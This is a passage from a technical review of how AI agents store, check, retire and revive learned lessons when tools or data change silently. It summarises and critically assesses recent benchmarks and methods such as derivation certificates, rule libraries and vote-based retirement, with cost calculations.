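Reading back the result worked with both kinds of documentation, but it took 6.5 and 10.6 calls, compared with about three for valid experience. Those figures include repairing the mistake. Confirming a result that is already correct should take fewer calls, but the researchers didn't measure how many fewer. A service can save the agent a step by returning the stored object each time. Even then, in 59 of the 77 remaining failures, the agent received a visibly wrong object and did not try again.

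Reading back also happens after the action. The agent can still correct a calendar entry at that point, but it is too late to stop a payment to a stranger.

These services were small and artificial, each with one changed detail, and all six models ran in the same simple program. Real updates often change several things at once and produce some errors, which would make them easier to notice. The models also differed greatly, so an agent built on a model that routinely checks its work might have little trouble.

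An agent may also learn to check from its own records. Xu and colleagues replaced the agent's earlier task with one they had written. The agent succeeded 58 percent of the time when that history contained only the call, and 88 percent when it also contained a step that read back the result. The agents copied the step along with the call. A lesson that includes its own check may therefore be safer than one that records only what worked. A benchmark with histories that researchers wrote carefully can also make outdated experience look much less harmful than it is.

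### Benchmarks of outdated memory

Three recent benchmarks test whether agents keep using old information, but none includes silent changes in tools.

*STALE* (Chao, Bai et al., 2026) presents 400 scenarios in which a later remark undermines an earlier fact without contradicting it. For example, a user who cycles to work mentions months later that they have broken a leg. The best general-purpose model tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 55 percent of the test questions correctly. It did worst on questions written as if the old fact were still true, such as a request for a bicycle maintenance plan. The clue is always in the conversation, so the benchmark doesn't test whether an agent would go and look for one.

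In *Supersede* (Patel, 2026), the model's difficulty with updated facts was in keeping notes. GPT-5.4 answered 92 percent of questions about these facts correctly when it had the relevant conversations in view, but 77 percent when it had to rely on notes of at most 300 characters, which it rewrote after each session. The users had mentioned every update, and the model only answered questions, without using tools or taking actions.

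Zhu, Ro and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agents Are Aging Too*, compared ten memory systems on the AgingBench benchmark. None was best at avoiding all four kinds of failure they measured. With GPT-4o mini, a system that retrieved raw passages lost no stored facts but gave an old value for 57 percent of the facts that had changed. A system that kept rewriting its memory to fit a limit gave an old value for only 19 percent but lost 88 percent of its stored facts. Here too, the sessions contained every new value.

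An agent can do well on all three by making better use of the information it has already received. After a silent change, it has received no new information, so it has to query the environment.

### Storing what a lesson depends on

Ren and Zhang (2026), in *When Nothing Announces the Change*, propose a method called Derivation-Certificate Memory. Along with each lesson, the agent stores a certificate, which is a short list of the facts the lesson depends on. It works as follows:

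1. After a success, the agent saves the answer or the target of the action. It also saves a few read-only queries and the values they returned.
2. When a matching task arrives, a program runs those queries again, without calling the language model.
3. If every value is the same as before, the agent reuses the lesson.
4. If any value differs, the agent solves the task afresh and stores a new certificate.

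Suppose an agent has to repay a friend but has only the friend's phone number. It looks up the number in the contacts, finds the friend's payment account and sends the money. The certificate records the contact and account that belong to that number. If the number later passes to someone else, the lookup returns a different contact, so the agent doesn't reuse the old account.

For the billing rule, one query could check whether the billing table has received any updates in the past day. It would return "yes" throughout March and "no" soon after the June switch, before the agent answered any sales question incorrectly.

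A similar check could compare the current tool definition with the one in use when the agent learned the tool. In the calendar experiment, this would catch the change from "attendees" to "guests" even if the language model missed it. It would not catch a reversed priority scale, because the definition is identical in both versions. To catch that change, the program would have to compare the documentation. If the documentation didn't explain the scale, the agent would have to send a test request and read back the result.

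A certificate is exact if it covers everything that could change the answer. For a question about one document, a digital fingerprint of the full text is enough, since any edit alters the fingerprint. Other questions depend on many records. To confirm which song in a library has the most plays, the program would have to query every song. Ren and Zhang save time by storing the list of songs and the play counts of only the top three. Their certificate detects an added or removed song, or a change in those counts, but not a song that jumps from tenth place to first.

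They tested such jumps on 18 tasks. The partial check missed all 18 and the full scan caught all 18. The partial check needed about 9 queries on average and the full scan 28, which was still less work than having the language model solve the task again.

### The StaleWorld experiment

Ren and Zhang's benchmark, StaleWorld, has 787 tasks in a simulation of everyday apps for payments, messages, music and notes. Each agent attempted the same task six times. The apps returned to their starting state after each attempt, but the agent kept its memory. In one arm the data stayed the same, while in the other the researchers edited the database after the third attempt, for example by giving a phone number to a different contact. They prepared 3,608 versions of the databases and recalculated the correct answer for each one.

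Both arms used the same agent, instructions and budget, so the difference between the arms over the last three attempts shows how much damage the edit did. The table gives results for the 700 tasks in the main comparison. Cost is an index that combines queries, model calls and the amount of text processed.

| Method | Success, data unchanged | Success, data changed | Cost per success after the change |
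|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 72% | 69% | 219 |
| Ordinary retrieval | 83% | 18% | 379 |
| Certificates | 81% | 71% | 163 |

Ordinary retrieval was the best method before the change and by far the worst after it. On tasks that asked for an answer, its success rate fell from 98 percent to less than 2 percent. When the data were stable, certificates scored two points lower than ordinary retrieval. Ren and Zhang attribute this gap to differences in the prompts and to discarding good notes after an attempt ran out of time, not to the checks themselves.

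After a change, an agent with certificates did only slightly better than one with no memory, as expected, because when a check fails the agent has to solve the task from scratch. In nine in ten of its remaining failures, the agent ran out of steps. Most of the benefit of certificates came from lower costs and from a higher success rate while the data were stable.

The most serious errors were actions on the wrong target, such as payments to the wrong person. In 849 attempts at action tasks after the change, retrieval made 143 of these errors, while certificates and no memory made one each. Retrieval still looked best on completion rate alone, with 43 percent of these tasks completed correctly, compared with 41 percent for certificates and 37 percent for no memory.

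In a smaller comparison of 100 tasks, another agent dropped a note as soon as an attempt failed. It received a perfect signal of every failure, which real agents rarely have, but even a perfect signal can't prevent the first mistake. The agent succeeded in only 25 percent of the first attempts after the change, compared with 65 percent for certificates. Its success rate rose to about 77 percent in the fifth and sixth attempts, still below the 86 percent it averaged when the data stayed the same. It acted on the wrong target ten times.

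Discarding notes at a fixed age didn't work well either. In a test with ten attempts per task and changes at irregular times, agents that discarded notes after two to four attempts succeeded 66 to 70 percent of the time after a change. A version of the certificate method that also showed the agent which facts had changed reached 89 percent. Agents with shorter age limits also more often solved tasks from scratch when nothing relevant had changed.

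Certificates also did not wrongly reject any lessons in 3,271 checks after irrelevant edits. When Ren and Zhang instead simulated a check on the full state of the data, it rejected 41 percent of valid lessons of one common type.

These error rates are optimistic because Ren and Zhang designed both the checks and the changes. They wrote checks by hand for 691 of the 787 tasks and confirmed beforehand that each check would reject the specific edit made to its task. The checks' rejection of all 537 expired lessons in the main experiment is therefore weak evidence that they would catch changes nobody anticipated. The jumping songs show how the checks can miss such a change.

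Ren and Zhang also set aside 87 tasks of unfamiliar kinds, for which the language model had to write its own checks. It produced a usable certificate for 54. The checks rejected 34 of 37 expired lessons and missed the other three because they omitted a fact each lesson depended on. After the change, the agent succeeded 56 percent of the time, compared with 55 percent without memory and 37 percent with retrieval. Each success cost 23 percent less than it did without memory. These results are probably a better guide to how an agent would perform on unfamiliar tasks, though they come from one language model and simulated apps.

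### When a check is worth its cost

An agent with a stored lesson can trust it, check it first, or ignore it and solve the task afresh. Let p be the chance that the lesson has expired since the agent last confirmed it, and L the damage from acting on an expired lesson. Let C be the cost of a check, S the cost of solving afresh and R the cost of reusing the lesson. If checks are exact and solving afresh gives the right result, the expected costs are:

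- trusting: R + pL
- checking: C + (1 − p)R + pS
- solving afresh: S

Subtracting R from the first two shows that checking beats trusting when

pL > C + p(S − R)

The left side is the expected damage that the check prevents. The right side is the work of checking plus the extra work when the check fails. Checking must also take less work on average than solving afresh, which requires C < (1 − p)(S − R).

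Suppose that reusing a stored payment account costs 1 cent, finding the account afresh costs 20 cents and checking the stored one costs 2 cents. If there is a 1 percent chance that the account has changed, checking adds 2 + 0.01 × 19, or 2.19 cents, on average. Skipping the check carries a 1 percent chance of a mistake, so the agent should check whenever a mistake would cost more than 2.19 / 0.01 = 219 cents, or $2.19.

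For an unrecoverable $50 payment, trusting has an expected cost of 51 cents, checking 3.2 cents and solving afresh 20 cents. If the agent is only drafting a payment for a person to review, and a mistake would waste 50 cents of that person's time, trusting costs 1.5 cents and is the best choice. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) makes the same point with an agent about to ship either routine printed documents or a valuable item. The memory is the same in both cases, but for the documents a check costs more than a mistake.

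The chance of a change grows with the time since the last check. If such accounts change at random about once every 100 days, the chance is 1 percent after a day and 26 percent after 30 days. With the costs above, the agent should check the account before making a $50 payment if more than about an hour has passed since the last check. If it is only drafting payments for review, it can wait almost a week. An agent can estimate the rate of change by logging how often its checks find a change, preferably over many similar lessons.

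Real checks miss some changes. If a check catches a share c of them, replace p with pc on both sides of the rule for choosing between checking and trusting. The decision usually stays the same, but the missed changes still do damage. With a check that catches 92 percent of changes, close to the 34 out of 37 above, checking a $50 payment has an expected cost of about 7 cents. For a $500 payment, the expected cost is about 43 cents, so the agent should instead pay the 20 cents to find the account from scratch.

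Checking a lesson stops being worthwhile when it depends on so many facts that confirming them takes as much work as starting again. In Ren and Zhang's simulations, solving a problem from scratch took about 11.5 units of work. Checking an answer that depended on one fact, and reusing it if it was still valid, took 6 units on average, but for answers that combined many records, it took as much work as solving from scratch.

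### When the premises can't be queried

A certificate confirms that the facts behind a lesson haven't changed, but not that the lesson was ever true. If the billing table was never better than the profile table, and the rule got 14 out of 20 only by luck, the billing table will keep receiving updates and the check will keep passing. The agent still needs fresh tasks to detect a lesson that succeeded by luck.

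Some premises are unsafe to test. An agent can't repeat a large payment just to see whether the payment system still works the same way. *GLOVE* (2026) describes a method for checking an agent's memories against its environment. When a test would be unsafe, the method sets a contradicted memory aside until evidence gathered safely confirms it. The paper lists passive observation, tests in an isolated copy and feedback from later tasks as possible sources of this evidence.

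Changes in markets are even harder to detect. Before each trade, an investor can check the fee, the cost of borrowing a share and whether the share is still listed. These checks are worth making because a change in any of the three can ruin a strategy. But a strategy that buys recent winners also depends on how other investors react to news, which no database records, and on how many of them are already making the same trade, which data on holdings and short sales show only partially and after a delay. No record shows when a market regime last changed, so the investor has to infer a change from prices and returns, which can take years for an ordinary strategy.

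## Retiring, keeping and reviving stored lessons

An agent that has stopped trusting a lesson still has to decide what to do with it. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call this the retention-forgetting dilemma in *Closing the Feedback Loop*. If the agent keeps every lesson, its context fills with contradictory rules, and it may follow one that no longer holds. If it deletes every lesson that fails, it has to relearn those lessons when the old conditions return. A fraud-detection agent, for example, would have to relearn the same seasonal patterns every November.

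An agent that keeps every stored lesson can do worse than one with no memory. In *TEPA*, Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) simulated an agent that stored which way of using its tools worked for each kind of task, then reversed the correct choices without notice. After the full reversal, an agent that only added to its memory succeeded 21 percent of the time, compared with 31 percent for an agent without memory and 95 percent for one that moved contradicted entries to an archive. The simulation used simple programs instead of language models and labelled every entry by topic, which made contradictions much easier to find than in an agent's free-text notes.

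### Amazon's rule library

Cui and colleagues designed a library that deactivates rules without deleting them. Each rule states a condition the agent can observe and what to do when it holds. Each rule also has an evidence log that records each time the system evaluated the rule, under what conditions, and whether the rule helped. Higher-level guidance, which they call skills, covers which rule takes priority, how to settle conflicts, and when to abstain.

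Language models update the library after each batch of results. Once the outcome is known, a critic compares the agent's reasoning with and without the rules. A proposer adds the critic's judgements to the logs and writes new rules for errors that no existing rule covers. A curator then reads the logs, deactivates rules with consistently bad evidence, and revises the guidance. Rules are never edited in place, because the old evidence would not apply to the new wording.

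Rule 005 was one of the first nine rules in the library's test on stock charts. The curator later deactivated rules 005 and 007 and replaced them with rule 013. All three belong to a skill called "absorbed distribution", a chart-reading term for heavy selling that buyers take up without the price falling much. The skill still lists the two retired rules so that their failures can inform its guidance.

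Rule 005's log records the conditions under which it helped or hurt, so the curator could in principle reactivate it if the helpful conditions returned. But Cui and colleagues give no test for deciding when those conditions have returned, and they report no reactivated rules.

### The test on five stocks

The agent looked at a chart of 20 trading days for Apple, Amazon, Facebook, Alphabet or Microsoft and predicted the next five days. The lessons in the library came from 2013–2016 data, and the test used 2017 data. All four methods used Qwen3-VL-235B. The table gives averages and standard deviations over five runs.

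| Method | Directional accuracy | Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|
| No stored rules | 51.2% ± 2.2 | 0.53 ± 0.38 |
| Keep every rule | 46.3% ± 2.9 | −0.12 ± 0.32 |
| Score rules and rewrite them in place | 51.1% ± 1.8 | 0.36 ± 0.18 |
| Full library | 56.5% ± 1.0 | 1.00 ± 0.3 |

The full library did best on both measures, and keeping every rule did worse than having no rules. But all five runs used the same charts from the same year, so the spread between them measures how much the model's answers vary. It can't show whether the methods would rank the same way in another year.

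The paper gives no formula or time unit for its Sharpe ratio, but the ratio is almost certainly annual. The library's average return was 0.33 percent per trade. A ratio of 1.00 per trade would require a standard deviation of only 0.33 percentage points, yet nearly two-thirds of the five-day windows moved by at least 1 percent. With about 50 such windows in a year, an annual ratio of 1.00 implies a standard deviation of 2.3 points per trade, which is plausible.

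An annual Sharpe ratio measured over one year has a standard error of about 1. Pooling trades in five stocks could reduce it to about 0.4 if the trades were independent, but large technology shares tend to move together. Even with an error of 0.4, the library's lead of 0.47 over the agent without rules is only about one standard error.

A more basic problem with the accuracy figures is that an agent that always predicted a rise would beat the library. The test takes its data and scoring from *Hindsight Preference Optimization for Financial Time Series Advisory* (Cui, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which ignores moves of less than 1 percent. Of the 235 remaining windows, 160 were rises, so always predicting a rise would score 68 percent, compared with the library's 56.5 percent. An agent that guessed at random but predicted a rise 68 percent of the time would also be expected to score 56.5 percent.

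The library may therefore have done little more than make the agent predict rises more often, which would also have raised its returns in a rising market. The paper doesn't report how often each method predicted a rise, and it doesn't compare the results with the returns from simply holding the five stocks. The models' training data may also have included 2017 prices, although the charts showed no names or dates.

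The full library differs from the simpler methods in several ways at once, so the test can't show which part helped. The test also covers mostly rising markets, so it gives little evidence about whether keeping retired rules helps when earlier conditions return.

### How much evidence should retire a lesson

Cui and colleagues let the curator judge when to retire a rule, with no numerical threshold. The evidence for each rule was probably thin, because the learning phase covered about eight batches of 16 predictions and produced at least 17 rules. They mention a rule that three episodes confirm and five contradict, but a rule that is right 60 percent of the time will do at least that badly over eight episodes 17 percent of the time.

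Other systems count votes. ExpeL gives a new lesson two points, adds one for each vote in favour, subtracts one for each vote against, and deletes the lesson at zero. *Many Steps into One* (Zhou, Rong and colleagues, 2026) shows that this rule can keep a lesson that has become less reliable. If a lesson's success rate falls from 95 to 75 percent, it still gains three points on average for every one it loses, so its score tends to keep rising. It then has at least an 89 percent chance of staying in the library for good.

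The likelihood-ratio CUSUM described earlier avoids this by giving failures more weight. To detect a fall in success rate from 95 to 75 percent, one failure should count about as much as seven successes. In an experiment that edited the facts behind stored answers, vote counters modelled on ExpeL and a similar system, ACE, left about half of the outdated lessons in use at the end, while the likelihood-ratio rule left 2 percent. The experiment had a reliable way to check answers, which many agents lack.

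When Zhou, Rong and colleagues retire a lesson, they also start collecting evidence for its replacement from scratch. The agent solves tasks as usual while a program tests the new lesson in parallel. The agent starts using the lesson only when an e-process shows that using it is worthwhile. A revived lesson could go through the same trial, so that its successes from before the change don't count in its favour.

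A rule that reacts very quickly can instead withdraw lessons that usually work. TEPA can withdraw an entry after three outcomes if fewer than 34 percent support it, so two failures out of three are enough. That is reasonable for the name of a tool's field, which is either right or wrong. But a lesson that works 70 percent of the time has a 22 percent chance of failing at least two of its first three uses.

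### A bad rule or a good rule in the wrong place

A lesson can also fail because the agent used it where it doesn't apply. Hao, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Remembering Is Not Enough*, built DiscernMem, which checks for this before changing a lesson. It is designed for teams of agents, in which one agent's mistake can hide the value of another's lesson. After a task, DiscernMem runs the whole team again, once with only the lesson in question and once with no lessons. If the lesson made the result worse, a language model checks whether the situation matched the lesson's stated conditions.

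When the situation didn't match, the system leaves the rule's text alone and adds an exception to the conditions if it can identify one. These failures don't count towards retirement. When the situation did match and the model can point to a specific fault, the system tries to repair the rule. It accepts a repair only if the new version does about as well as both the old rule and no rule on the current task and on a sample of earlier ones. If every repair fails, the rule becomes inactive.

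The system still compares new proposals with inactive rules. If the agent learns an equivalent rule again, the system attaches it to the old record and tests it, so the retired rule can return to use.

DiscernMem's average scores were 0.5, 0.7 and 4.3 points above the best rival's in three multi-agent systems. All the experiments used the same small model. Two of the three gains are small, and the extra runs require considerable computation.

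### What repeated rewriting does to a lesson

Many agents revise their lessons after every task. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested this on puzzles from ARC-AGI, which require inferring the rule that transforms one coloured grid into another. The researchers took 19 puzzles that GPT-5.4 had solved without memory and had it write lessons from the correct solutions. When the model updated its lessons after each puzzle, its accuracy on those puzzles fell from 100 to about 53 percent by the tenth round. When it wrote lessons from all the solutions at once, accuracy stayed at 100 percent.

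Part of that fall may come from how the researchers chose the puzzles. A model that has solved 19 puzzles once will probably miss some of them on a second try, even without memory. In ten runs on a larger set of 33 puzzles, average accuracy was 58.5 percent without memory, 55.1 percent after one round of lesson-writing and 38.5 percent after ten. The choice of puzzles can't explain the fall between the first and tenth rounds.

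Zhang and colleagues then varied what the model could do when it updated its lessons, using the same experiences in the same order.

| What the model could do | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Rewrite existing lessons | 43.2% |
| Only add lessons | 50.0% |
| Add and delete lessons, but not edit them | 64.0% |
| Only add lessons, without seeing earlier ones | 70.0% |
| Keep the raw episodes and write no lessons | 76.6% |

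Deleting lessons helped, but editing them did harm. Hiding earlier lessons from the model when it wrote later ones raised accuracy by 20 points, so the earlier lessons had affected what it wrote. Even the best way of writing lessons did worse than keeping the original episodes.

On a web page about *Useful memories become faulty when continuously updated by LLMs*, Zhang gives an example of how repeated rewriting can remove the useful detail from a lesson. One task was to recolour the largest object in a grid. The first version of the lesson mentioned "max size", but after 49 rewrites it referred only to "a derived per-object numeric attribute", so the agent could no longer learn from it what to measure.

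Raw episodes also did well on other benchmarks. In simulated household tasks, GPT-5.4 mini succeeded 54 percent of the time without memory and 90 percent with every past episode in its context. Three methods that turned the episodes into lessons reached 58, 65 and 79 percent. But on a benchmark of everyday apps, Claude Haiku 4.5 did better with lessons from ACE, scoring 74 percent compared with 66 percent when it had every episode.

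Episodes take up far more space than lessons, and in the calendar experiment outdated episodes did more damage than outdated notes. An agent can avoid both problems by storing episodes outside its context and linking each lesson to the episodes it came from. It can then check a lesson against those episodes, or rewrite it from them instead of from its previous version.

### When the order of tasks matters

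In *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, Ye, Li and colleagues at Salesforce (2026) re-tested two well-known methods for learning from experience, ReasoningBank and Agent Workflow Memory. They ran each three times in every setting, because most earlier studies had reported a single run. They also shuffled the tasks. The usual order of WebArena, a benchmark of 812 web-browsing tasks, puts many easy ones first, so an agent without memory passes about 75 percent of tasks at the start but less than 40 percent later on.

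With tasks in the usual order, ReasoningBank raised the average success rate from 54.8 to 56.3 percent. This 1.5-point gain could easily be chance, since there were only three runs (p = 0.23). In two shuffled orders, the agent scored an average of 4.5 points lower than it did without memory. Learning also made results less repeatable. The spread between runs increased in 17 of 24 cases (two methods, each on 12 groups of tasks), probably because an early accident changes which lessons the agent later writes and uses.

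Some of the lessons could never have worked. The agent could only use a browser, but it wrote lessons that recommended calling a website's API directly. Other lessons advised asking the user for confirmation, which the test didn't allow, so an agent following them could wait until time ran out.

When the map site failed to load during map tasks, the agent estimated distances with the Haversine formula, which gives the shortest distance between two points on a globe and ignores roads. The estimate was occasionally close enough to pass, which led the agent to store the trick as a lesson and use it more and more often. The earlier this lucky lesson entered memory, the more tasks it affected afterwards.

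Ye and colleagues gave the model that writes lessons more information, including the scoring criteria, error messages from the browser and a list of actions to avoid. This raised ReasoningBank's success rate from 49.8 to 52.7 percent in one shuffled order and by 1.1 points in the other. Both results were still below the 54.8 percent the agent achieved without memory.

### Skills written by people and by models

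*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 87 tasks, with and without skills that people had written or selected, across 18 combinations of model and harness. These curated skills raised the average pass rate from 33.9 to 50.5 percent. In three of the combinations, the agents also wrote their own skills before solving the tasks. They scored 8.1 to 11.5 points lower with those skills than with none, but 18 to 25 points higher with the curated ones.

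The agents sometimes put effort they needed for the task into writing skills, failed to find the skills they had written, or followed wrong instructions that were stated confidently. The size of the loss is uncertain. *SoK* (2026) reports an average loss of only 1.3 points on an earlier version of the benchmark with seven combinations.

Neither figure applies directly to lessons learned from results, because the agents wrote these skills in advance. The benefit of curated skills is probably overstated for ordinary work, since the organisers rejected tasks on which skills made no measurable difference.

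Short curated skills raised pass rates by 19.0 points and standard-length ones by 21.5, while the most comprehensive documents added only 0.7. Tasks with four or more skills gained about 10 points, compared with 18 or 19 for tasks with fewer. The tasks may have differed in other ways, but the pattern suggests that retiring marginal lessons can help even when they are true.

Curated skills lowered the pass rate on 13 of the 87 tasks, usually because a skill prescribed one elaborate procedure without specifying when a simpler one would do. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) used 84 of the same tasks and found that performance also dropped substantially when agents had to choose which skills to load from a set that included irrelevant ones.

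### What to record with each lesson

An agent can't decide whether to retire or revive a lesson from its text alone. For the billing rule, a usable record might look like this:

| Field | Example | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Sales questions from March, with links to the original attempts | Checking the rule against the original evidence |
| Number of trials | Best of 40 rules, each tested on 20 questions | Estimating how much of the score was luck |
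| Conditions | Questions about the billing country, not the delivery country | Separating a bad rule from misuse |
| Score on fresh data | 68 of 100 new questions, compared with 51 without the rule | Setting a baseline for monitoring |
| Last check | 30 June: no updates to the billing table in the past day | Deciding when to check again |
| Reason for retirement | The company moved billing to another system | Knowing what would justify a revival |

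Existing systems keep only parts of this record. TEPA stores a lesson's topic, its claim, the counts for and against it, its status and its creation date. DiscernMem stores conditions for use, measured effects and earlier corrections, and Amazon's library stores a log of individual episodes. None of these descriptions includes how many candidates the agent chose the lesson from, although that number is easy to save at the time and often impossible to reconstruct later.

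The reason an agent retired a lesson should determine whether it tests the lesson again. If it retired the rule because the company replaced its old billing system, it has good grounds to retest the rule when that system returns. If the rule failed on new questions from March, it probably never worked, and the old system's return would be no reason to retry it. When the agent doesn't know why a lesson failed, it should record that too, so that nobody later treats a guess about the cause as established.

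When an agent retests many retired lessons, some will probably pass by luck. If it retries 60 worthless lessons on 20 new tasks each, three or four of them should succeed on 14 or more. The agent should count every retest among the lesson's trials. If a lesson passes, the agent should confirm it on further tasks before using it again.
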